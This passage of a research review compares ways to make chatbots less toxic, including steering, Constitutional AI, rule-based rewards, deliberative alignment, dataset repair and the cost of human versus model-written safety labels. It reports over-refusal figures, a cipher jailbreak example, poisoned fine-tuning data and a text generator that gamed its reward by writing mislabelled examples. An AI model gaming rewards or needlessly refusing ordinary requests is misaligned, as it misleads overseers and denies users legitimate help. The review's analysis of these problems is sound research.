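TIDE still has the lower average in every row, so its advantage doesn't come only from quirks of Perspective. But its lead over RAD shrinks from 0.053 to 0.007 on GPT-2 Large and is just as small on Llama. The paper doesn't report the share of toxic openings according to Detoxify, so this check doesn't cover its most striking figure.

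### From sentence completion to chatbots

The models in the TIDE experiments had no safety training and only continued text. A chatbot with safety training tends either to refuse or to comply, with little in between, so a small change to its input might have no effect. In their second study, Saglam and Kalogerias applied the same search to five chat models. They replaced Perspective with OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a reply in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. The search stopped when the highest category score fell below 0.1 or after ten rounds.

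The table shows how many prompts led to flagged replies before and after steering:

| Model | 2,000 disguised harmful requests | 400 direct harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 |

Four models had no flagged replies left, and most searches on them needed only one or two rounds. But the same scorer again guided the search and counted the failures. The models also stopped after 128 tokens, so the test could miss a reply that turned harmful later. Some of the original failures may have been harmless, because the service can flag a refusal that repeats the harmful request.

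The researchers also tested the method on 210 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Without steering, each model gave at most three flagged replies. Steering removed them all and did not raise average harm scores. Saglam and Kalogerias take this as evidence that the method doesn't make chatbots refuse too much, but harm scores can't establish that because a needless refusal would also score as harmless. A better reason for confidence is that the program makes no change when the first reply scores below 0.1, as nearly all the replies to harmless prompts probably did.

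For toxic agreement, the choice of scorer is a more serious problem. The moderation service scored only the chatbot's reply, just as Perspective scored only the continuation in the earlier study. Perspective's results on DiaSafety showed that scorers like these are poor at detecting toxic agreement, so the search would often never start. A scorer that also takes the user's message as input could replace the moderation service without any change to the method, but neither study tested one.

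The operator also needs access to the input embeddings, which rules out models available only through a company's online service. Gemma, the smallest model, was the only one that kept producing flagged replies. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that its safety training may be too thin, or its embeddings too small, for the search to find a safe reply nearby. They conclude that their method "amplifies existing safety alignment" and can't fully replace it.

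## The case for keeping the training and letting models write the labels

If steering mostly amplifies the safety training a model already has, the model still needs that training. Supporters of model-written labels accept this and think fine-tuning works. They see human annotation as the slow and expensive part, so they keep the training and have a language model write the labels.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argues for keeping the training and letting a model write the labels. Human safety data is expensive and has to be renewed, and annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. To correct a mistake like this, a developer often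 has to relabel the data or collect more. If a model writes the labels, the developer can change its instructions and run the labelling again.

### Constitutional AI

The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic. The "constitution" is a short list of principles that a model uses to judge replies. The paper introduced the name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" for the second half of the method, in which preference labels from a model replace those from human annotators.

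The process starts with a chatbot that has learned only to be helpful and therefore goes along with many harmful requests. Suppose a user tells it that women exaggerate their problems at work. The steps below are the paper's, but the replies are invented:

1. The chatbot drafts a reply: "So true, some people love drama."
2. A program adds an instruction to point out anything harmful in the draft, such as racism, sexism or toxicity. The chatbot writes that its reply endorses a stereotype about women.
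3. The program adds an instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The chatbot writes, "I don't think that's fair. Many of those problems are real. Did something happen at your work?"
4. The program repeats the critique and revision until it has four revisions, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. A model with only pretraining is fine-tuned on the user's remark paired with each revision. The training data also includes helpful answers to ordinary requests.
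6. The fine-tuned model writes two new replies to the remark. A separate model reads both and picks one according to a principle, for example by choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.
7. These choices train a reward model, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly, as it would with human preference data.

The labels in step 6 can reflect the labelling model's uncertainty. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the first reply and 0.2 to the second, the program rescales these to 0.75 and 0.25 and uses them as the training target. Bai and colleagues found that this worked much better than recording a plain win for the first reply.

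Only the 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness came entirely from a model. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. People also supplied 135,296 comparisons of which reply was more helpful. The researchers wrote the principles, which they admit they chose ad hoc, and some worked examples for the labelling model.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished chatbots judged the one trained on AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human labels of both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test put the chatbot trained on human labels at a disadvantage. The workers who labelled its training data had chosen the more harmless reply, which was often evasive, whereas the researchers told the test workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than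 from having a model write the labels. Still, supporters can point out that instructions are easier to improve when a model does the labelling.

Too much of this training made some replies too harsh and added similar reassurance to most replies to provocative prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one over-trained version replied that the idea was completely false, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help.

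The critiques also mattered less than the method's description suggests. Even the largest model often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Large models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision.

### Rewarding replies for following simple rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves what counts as harmful up to the labelling model. Mu and colleagues instead had another language model grade each reply by checking a list of simple statements about it, for example that it contains a short apology, says it can't comply, or criticises the user's morals.

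One statement covers replies that don't follow from the conversation. The paper's example is a reply that suggests talking about something else and asks whether the user likes pizza. This is very close to the safe reply that Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot to give in 2020, which would count as a fault here.

For each statement, the grader estimates the probability that it is true of the reply. A program then adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model:

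R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R_helpful is the ordinary helpfulness score, φ₁ to φₙ are the grader's probabilities, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. In the table's example, a user asks for insulting jokes about immigrants, and the rules call for a refusal. The scores are invented, and the weights are +1 for refusing, −1 for judging the user and −2 for complying.

| Reply | R_helpful | Refuses | Judges the user | Complies | R_total |
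|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| The jokes | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.93 |

On helpfulness alone, the jokes would win. With the rules, the polite refusal comes first.

A program finds the weights by comparing pairs of replies with a known ranking. A model writes these replies to order, including an ideal refusal, flawed refusals and a reply with forbidden content. The loss for each pair is

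max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply))

which is zero only if the better reply leads by at least 1. In the example, the polite refusal leads the scolding one by 0.55, so the loss is 0.45, and the program could reduce it by increasing the penalty for judging the user.

The method needed a written policy, the human preferences behind the helpfulness score, and 518 replies that the researchers labelled by hand to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model on safety data from experienced annotators, who rated four replies to each prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the results for the largest models. Researchers judged the replies for the first two columns without knowing which model wrote them. The last column shows how often Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated replies to 790 unsafe prompts from real users as safe.

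| Training data | Safe replies | Harmless requests not refused | Safe replies to real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Human labels produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with rules. Much of this over-refusal may come from a mistake in how the researchers collected the data. The first model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test, because too few harmless prompts in its training data came with a refusal marked as a bad reply. The researchers added some refusals by hand and retrained the model, which gave the result in the table. A better-balanced dataset might have improved that result further.

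Mu and colleagues treat this mistake as a reason to prefer rules. They discovered it only after training, and collecting human data again is slow, whereas a correction to the grader's instructions applies to every reply at once.

The rules mainly concern requests for harmful content, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would agree with a user's insults. A developer could add a statement about endorsing demeaning claims, but the existing rule against judging the user could discourage the disagreement that ProsocialDialog was designed to teach. People would have to decide how to balance disagreeing with users against not judging them.

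### Teaching the model the policy

Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards use written rules to produce training labels, but the chatbot doesn't get to read the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach them directly to a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the first method to align reasoning models with selected examples of safety reasoning. It works like this:

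1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, a program puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt. The model writes its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then a reply. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. The program removes the policy from the examples, and the model trains on the prompt, reasoning and reply. This teaches it to recall the policy without having it in the prompt, much as context distillation teaches a model to behave as if it had a prompt.
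4. The model then practises on more prompts, and the reward model scores its replies against the policy.

People write the policy, but they don't have to write or label the example replies. The prompts also need safety categories so the program can choose the right part of the policy.

In one example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find them. The user also tells the model not to reveal the decoded message. In its reasoning, the model decodes the text, notes that the user is trying to trick it, applies the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

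OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and was also better at answering harmless requests. A much smaller test in *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) supports only the first claim. Out of 20 disguised harmful requests, o1 handled 17 safely and GPT-4o handled 13. Out of 20 harmless requests designed to look suspicious, o1 refused two and GPT-4o refused none, but that difference is too small to show that o1 refuses harmless requests more often.

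Other developers have tried to get the same benefit by training a weaker model on a stronger model's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), using seven "teacher" models and six "students" of up to 14 billion weights. Larger teachers wrote safer examples but did not always produce safer students. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general abilities. After learning from the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights, the largest student lost about half its score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

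Student models that had learned to reason about safety still gave unsafe replies. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt and found that in many cases where a student had failed, more than half of the eight were safe. The internal representations behind the unsafe replies also looked more like those of the same model before safety training. This suggests that the old behaviour had survived alongside the new reasoning.

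A program used this resemblance to choose among the eight replies, picking the one whose internal numbers differed most from those of the original model. This cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test, but somewhat reduced general ability. A further round of reinforcement learning did not remove the need for this selection.

The study used Llama Guard 3 both to filter the training examples and to judge the final replies, so its test could miss faults that this classifier tends to overlook. The students were also small models that learned from other models, whereas OpenAI's method trains a strong model on its own reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence about low-cost copies of deliberative alignment than about OpenAI's version.

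### What developers report using

Leading developers use these methods in their products. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says that OpenAI has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. The company also used deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models and built on it for GPT-5 in August 2025.

The method for GPT-5 appears in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). A reasoning model reads a prompt together with the safety policy and writes the example reply, and a second model removes unsafe examples. The reply can answer in full, give only general information that the policy allows, or refuse and suggest an alternative. In the next stage, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is their product:

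r = h × s

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives might get 0.5. The formula therefore discourages both unsafe answers and unhelpful refusals.

Yuan and colleagues compared the new training with training based on refusals, using two otherwise matched models and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, some of which concerned hate speech. The model given the new training replied more safely to ambiguous requests and about as safely to openly malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more helpful, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered alternatives instead of only refusing.

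At OpenAI, models write and filter the example replies for this stage of safety training. The paper's description of the method doesn't specify how much human labelling went into the two reward models, so readers can't work out the overall mix of human and model-written data from it.

Meta used both human-written and model-written safety data for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets* (Ajayi, Negi and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators wrote provocative prompts and safe answers to them. *TuneShield* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model also wrote some of the safe answers itself, through context distillation with a safety instruction.

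*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a similar division of work, used to train a safety classifier, not a chatbot. Experts define the categories of risk, people write seed examples, including borderline ones, and language models then produce many variations. Two of the seeds are requests for music that suggest self-harm, one openly and the other only by asking for songs "for when everything feels pointless and empty".

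### Repairing the dialogues a developer already has

A developer with a collection of ordinary conversations could keep the users' messages and replace only the unsafe replies. This may not require a written policy or a reasoning model.

Ajayi and colleagues found a safe alternative to each unsafe reply without generating any new text. They trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled pairs from DiaSafety and used it to sort the dataset into safe and unsafe replies. For each unsafe reply, they then searched the dataset for the safe reply that best matched the user's message. They tried both BM25, which matches words, and a dense retriever, which matches meanings.

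In one case, a parent of four writes that the children's father has been removed for abuse, and the original reply is "That's a great story." BM25 replaces it with a remark about owning two pairs of shoes and a full face mask, because the user's message also contains the word "full". The dense retriever finds a reply telling the user to get help and focus on the children.

Three people rated 50 pairs from each version of the dataset. They found 14 to 16 unsafe replies in the original sample and 5 to 7 in each revised one. At least one in ten of the revised replies was therefore still unsafe, often because it gave medical advice. The classifier was right only 75% of the time, which probably explains some of these failures. The raters judged 35 to 39 of BM25's replies relevant, compared with 43 to 47 of the dense retriever's.

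The method is cheap because it reuses what people have already written and labelled. But it can't supply a good answer to a particular kind of abuse if the collection doesn't contain one.

Cheruvu and colleagues get around this by having a model write the replacements. Their system, TuneShield, is for developers who fine-tune a chatbot on conversations that may contain toxic replies, whether by accident or because an attacker planted them:

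1. A safety-trained language model, Llama 2 Chat, reads each message and reply and says whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. If it gives "no" a probability above 0.5, the program flags the pair.
2. The program replaces each flagged reply, either with a stock sentence or with an empathetic reply that Llama 2 Chat writes for that conversation.
3. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.
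4. The chatbot then trains on pairs made of the new reply and the toxic one it replaced.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. For each pair, it tries to maximise

log σ(β log[π(y_new | x) ÷ π_ref(y_new | x)] − β log[π(y_toxic | x) ÷ π_ref(y_toxic | x)])

Here x is the conversation so far, y_new and y_toxic are the two replies, π is the probability that the chatbot being trained assigns to a reply, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this step. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the chatbot may move from the copy. At the start, both models assign the same probabilities, so σ gives 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the new reply and halves that of the toxic one, σ gives 0.8.

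Cheruvu and colleagues tested TuneShield on a Llama 2 chatbot with 22,000 training pairs. A tenth of the pairs contained toxic replies from DiaSafety, which agreed with a toxic message, expressed bias or ignored a user's distress. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 59.6% of toxic test messages, compared with 13.1% when the data contained no toxic pairs. The table shows this percentage after different treatments, using three ways to flag the toxic pairs. In the table, replacements are the replies written for each conversation.

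| Treatment of flagged pairs | Llama 2 Chat | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 44.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Replace the toxic replies | 7.6% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
| Replace them and add preference training | 3.2% | 9.7% | 7.7% |

Replacing toxic replies worked far better than deleting them, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' argument that a chatbot needs examples of good answers to abuse. Preference training without the replacement step also did badly, leaving 30.9% of replies toxic.

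These figures may be too low in absolute terms, because the classifier that scored the final replies missed about 40% of toxic ones in its own tests. The flagging task was also fairly easy because the harmless pairs were friendly small talk, so a classifier could do well just by detecting hateful messages from the user. In real data, such a classifier might also flag a good rebuttal to a hateful message.

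### When the labelling model is wrong

The main objection to model-written labels is that a labelling model passes on its own errors. A mistake by one annotator affects the examples that person labelled, but a model can repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset.

TuneShield's results show that a chatbot can learn the faults that a labelling model misses. OpenAI's moderation service caught 84% of DiaSafety's biased replies but only 37% of those that ignored a user's distress. When Cheruvu and colleagues used the service to choose which training replies to replace, the resulting chatbot still gave toxic replies to 34% of the test messages about distress, compared with 6% of those that invited bias. Preference training reduced the 34% to 20%, so the chatbot partly generalised from the faults the service had caught to those it had missed.

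TuneShield's repair was weakest for toxic agreement, the most common fault in the data. When the researchers deliberately made their classifier miss 85% of these cases, the chatbot still gave toxic replies to 46% of the relevant messages after the full treatment. When the classifier missed 55%, it did so for 28%. The researchers conclude that TuneShield can tolerate extreme bias in a classifier, but that holds much better for the other two faults than for toxic agreement.

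A model can also learn to exploit the labelling process. Ilin and colleagues rewarded a text generator for producing examples that were difficult for their safety classifier. It began writing unsafe text when they requested safe examples, and vice versa. These examples were difficult only because their labels were wrong. The researchers advise treating all labels on generated text as weak until someone has cleaned the data.

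Supporters reply that labelling improves as models do. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the smallest grader correctly judged about 44% of the statements it checked, and the largest about 94%. Chatbots trained with weaker graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests. The supporters' argument is convincing for simple statements, such as "the response contains an apology", but less so for disputed questions, such as what counts as a demeaning opinion, because a larger model may apply the same bias more consistently.

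Supporters of model-written labels also point out that human labels contain systematic errors. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, and OpenAI's first human-labelled dataset taught a model to refuse everything. In both cases, many annotators followed the same incomplete instructions, so adding more annotators would not have solved the problem.

OpenAI warns that using models for grading reduces human oversight and could amplify bias, and it suggests combining rules with human feedback. A small set of independently labelled examples can at least reveal faults that a model misses. Cheruvu and colleagues could see which faults the moderation service missed because DiaSafety already had separate labels for each kind of fault.

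## What hand-labelled data costs and how much of it is needed

A small set of independent human labels is cheap, and even supporters of model-written labels want one for checking. Critics object to the cost of the much larger sets used to train the chatbot. The strength of their objection depends on the price of a usable dialogue and the number of dialogues a developer needs.

### The price of one usable dialogue

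Someone has to write each dialogue, and other people usually check it. Some dialogues fail the check, so the developer pays for work it can't use. The developer also has to design the task, build an interface and manage the workers, which costs nearly as much for a small dataset as for a large one. The cost of one usable dialogue is therefore roughly

(w + k × c) ÷ a + F ÷ n

where w is the pay for writing, k is the number of checks, c is the pay for each check, a is the share of dialogues that pass, F is the total of the fixed costs and n is the number of usable dialogues.

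Suppose writing a dialogue costs $1.50, three people check it for $0.30 each, and fixed costs are $20,000. If 70% of dialogues pass, about the same share as in SaFeRDialogues, labour costs $3.43 per usable dialogue. Fixed costs add $0.50 per dialogue in a set of 40,000, but $20 per dialogue in a set of 1,000.

Published prices usually leave out some of these parts. The most useful one comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The team at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to provoke chatbots into harmful replies. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, producing preference data. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation.

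The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for 38,961 transcripts, or $1.54 per transcript. Pay at the lowest rate would alone come to about $58,000, so very little of the total can have gone on checking, and reviewers read only 1,000 of the transcripts. Unlike the annotators of ProsocialDialog and SafeConv, the workers didn't write any safe replies.

Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and the cost of training and running the models raise the total by "at least an order of magnitude". That brings it to at least $600,000, or about $15 per transcript. They tested four kinds of chatbot in three sizes, so a developer with one chatbot and a working interface should spend less on engineering and computing.

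Payment by the task also led some workers to reuse a template so they could finish more conversations per hour. They asked for an insulting term for one group after another, each starting with a different letter, and the researchers ended up paying for many near-copies of the same attack.

Other published figures are lower. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich et al., 2022) cites an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-written example, which excludes task design and interface work and isn't specific to safety dialogues. Wages also vary by country. The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average, while Anthropic's could earn at least $15.

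In 2022, Honovich and colleagues paid one or two cents for each example that an OpenAI model wrote. Only 113 of the 200 they inspected were correct, so a correct example cost up to 3.5 cents, which is still about a fourteenth of the lowest human price.

### What the same money buys

Cheaper data may teach a model less, so Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and model-written preference data by spending the same amount on each. They priced a human example at $1.30 by dividing Anthropic's $60,000 by the roughly 45,000 examples in the public version of its dataset and rounding down. Like the $1.54, this figure covers only labour.

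For the model-written data, a language model with 8 billion weights wrote conversations and two possible final replies to each. A larger model compared each pair of replies 32 times, in random order, and the reply it picked most often was taken as the better one. Each example cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation.

Nearly all of this money was spent on judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, including the roughly half of them that the researchers filtered out, and judging the rest cost $1,052.67. With a single vote per pair, each example would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would have been noisier.

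The table shows approximately how many examples each budget buys at these prices:

| Budget | Human | Model-written, helpfulness | Model-written, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation on the pairs. A language model compared the trained models' replies with reference replies on 2,048 test prompts for each task. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this judge preferred the trained model's reply.

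At every budget where the researchers tested both kinds of data, model-written data did at least as well as every human dataset, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it passed the best model-written result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched model-written data. Llama's best summarisation win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with model-written data.

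Small amounts of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41%. Training on 230 human examples lowered the rate to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to get back to 41%.

More model-written data didn't always help. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget, and the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers think the quality of the examples limited the results, because the examples all came from one small model and one judge. Results with human data improved more slowly but were still improving at the largest budget.

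Mixing examples from people and models did worse on average than using only the better of the two sources. Model-written examples are so much cheaper that a budget with 90% for people and 10% for models still buys about 14 model-written helpfulness examples for every human one. The researchers therefore tested splits that gave people 95% to 99% of the budget, but none combined the strengths of both sources.

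The results depended heavily on the source of the human data. Models trained on HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' replies under written guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Training on a dataset that inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments made all three models worse. Reddit users reward jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness, and their comments don't read like an assistant's replies.

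The exact size of the gap is open to doubt. The evaluation relied on a language model, which might favour text from other language models. Its judgements matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the researchers' matched each other, but this check covered only 50 pairs per task. The $1.30 is also a rough price for every human dataset except Anthropic's. HelpSteer3 has much longer examples, so it probably cost more, which would make human data look even worse. Varying the price between $1.00 and $1.60 did not change the conclusions.

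For toxicity, the bigger problem is that neither task tested safety. The helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests for help, not attempts to draw out abuse. The difference in price should carry over to safety data, but the difference in results might not. For example, in Mu and colleagues' comparison of safety training, the model trained on human labels was the safest but also refused the most.

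Based on the study's figures, the wages for human data also look affordable. A company that trains its own chatbot can easily pay $13,000. Even at $15 each, 10,000 examples would cost $150,000. Wages matter much more to university groups, small firms, and any developer who needs hundreds of thousands of examples.

### How many examples safety needs

The best-known argument for small datasets is *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a large LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Thirteen of them concerned safety. These were enough to teach the model to refuse some openly improper requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, but not to teach it when to refuse a polite request. The model was more likely to give an unsafe reply when the malicious intent was only implied.

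In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two LLaMA models and one Falcon model, none of which had previous safety training, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer without significantly reducing their scores on standard tests of ability. The requests used to test safety included 178 that invited hate speech.

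When trained on too many safety examples, the models began refusing harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as "How can I kill weeds?" The researchers call this exaggerated safety, a form of over-refusal. Most of the safe replies in the training data were refusals, so a model could do well in training by refusing anything that contained a word like "kill".

This result shows that safety training can work with little data, but it doesn't show that people have to write that data. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, and Bianchi and colleagues checked them by hand. People wrote the provocative questions, which came from the Anthropic collection.

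Later work with the same kind of data found that using more of it could worsen safety itself. *SafeMERGE* (2025) trained four chat models on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 examples from Bianchi's collection and scored their harmfulness on two tests. All four models were more harmful on both tests after 2,500 examples than after 1,000. For Qwen 2.5, the harmfulness score on one test fell from 11.1 with 100 examples to 5.8 with 500, then rose to 8.7 with 2,500. Each model went through its data ten times, so the larger sets also meant more training steps, and over-training may explain part of the rise.

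Preference training can keep improving for much longer as data is added. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) applied direct preference optimisation to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and tested it on harmful requests with added instructions that discourage refusals. The table shows how often the model gave harmful help after training on random subsets of a large preference dataset, and on a version filtered to keep only prompts with one clearly safe reply and one clearly unsafe one.

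| Training pairs | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Two thousand filtered pairs worked about as well as 40,000 unfiltered ones. At $1.30 of labour per pair, the smaller set costs $2,600 and the larger one $52,000, although someone first has to label enough pairs to filter. The version of the model that reached 0.3% also refused 69% of a set of harmless requests, up from 48% before the training. A larger Llama model trained on the filtered pairs reached zero on the same attack without becoming more likely to refuse harmless requests.

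Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tried to choose examples for the range of harms they cover. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of separate features. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons. A feature's safety score is

log(p_s ÷ (1 − p_s)) − log(p_g ÷ (1 − p_g))

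where p_s is the share of safety prompts that activate it and p_g is the share of general prompts that do. A feature that responds to 20% of safety prompts and 2% of general ones scores 2.5, and any feature with a score above zero counts as related to safety.

A program then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked eighth because almost every word related to a different risk. A 212-word prompt ranked 18,773rd because it repeated one theme, the justification of violent protest.

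The final set has 1,200 of these prompts and 1,200 harmless requests that look dangerous, each with a useful answer. The table compares this set with two larger collections, using a Llama 3.1 model. Each percentage is an average over several tests.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' selection | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random part | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
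| TRIDENT-Edge, complete | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random part | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, complete | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues had the best balance of the two measures, but not the safest model. Comparisons within each collection show the effect of quantity more clearly. Eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data reduced unsafe replies by only 0.3 percentage points, while over a hundred times as much WildJailbreak data reduced them by about two fifths.

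A smaller dataset also takes less compute to train on. Training on the selection took about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with 289 hours for WildJailbreak. But language models wrote much of this data, so the results are evidence about how much data a developer needs, not about whether people should write it.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns. Gains grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of safe examples, so going from 100 examples to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Its method matched another model's safety with as few as 20 safe examples per category, but it also used more than 10,000 unsafe examples per category.

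Some safety training levels off after a thousand examples, while other training keeps improving. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation in *Equilibrate RLHF*, based on experiments at Alibaba with up to 60,000 safety examples. They separate messages with hostile intent, such as insults and sarcasm, from messages that contain harmful material without such intent, such as a racial slur.

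As the researchers added data, safety on hostile messages improved quickly and then levelled off, while safety on messages with explicit harmful material kept rising. They argue that a model can learn a general way of responding to malice, but needs specific knowledge to recognise each harmful term. Their example is telling acetaminophen, a common painkiller, from acetomorphine, which is heroin. A model that can't do this can be safe only by refusing requests about both.

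Tan and colleagues therefore used 14,000 safety examples, 10,000 of them with explicit material. A Llama 3 model trained this way responded safely to 90% of real harmful queries, compared with 78% after ordinary preference training on 60,000 safety examples. They also changed the training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of data alone.

This explanation fits toxicity well. A chatbot might learn from a few hundred examples to respond calmly when a user insults it, but it could not learn from any general lesson that an unfamiliar word is a slur. The word must have appeared in its pretraining or safety data.

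None of these experiments measured toxic agreement, and reducing it may take more data than they needed. A model can learn to refuse from very little data because a refusal can use nearly the same words every time. Disagreeing well with a remark about women at work requires a reply specific to that remark. BlenderBot learned a handful of stock apologies from nearly 8,000 SaFeRDialogues answers, so even thousands of hand-written replies don't guarantee that a model learns to vary its own.

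### Delay and repeated collection

Some developers have collected far more data than these experiments suggest they need. BeaverTails, for example, has 334,000 question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels. Totals grow large partly because preference data goes out of date as the chatbot improves.

When Meta trained the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), each round of training changed the kind of replies the models produced. The reward model had been trained on older replies, and its accuracy could drop quickly on the new ones, so the developers collected fresh comparisons of replies from the latest version before each new round. They gathered data on helpfulness and safety separately, and annotators gave replies an extra safety label. A developer who follows this method has to pay for annotation throughout a project, even if no single round is large.

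Anthropic's crowdworkers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, so 1,000 conversations would take at most 100 hours of work, which twenty people could finish in a day. Most of the delay in correcting a newly discovered fault probably comes from recruiting workers, writing and testing instructions, checking the results and retraining the model. A developer who uses model-written labels avoids the recruiting but still has to do much of the rest.

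### Harm to the annotators

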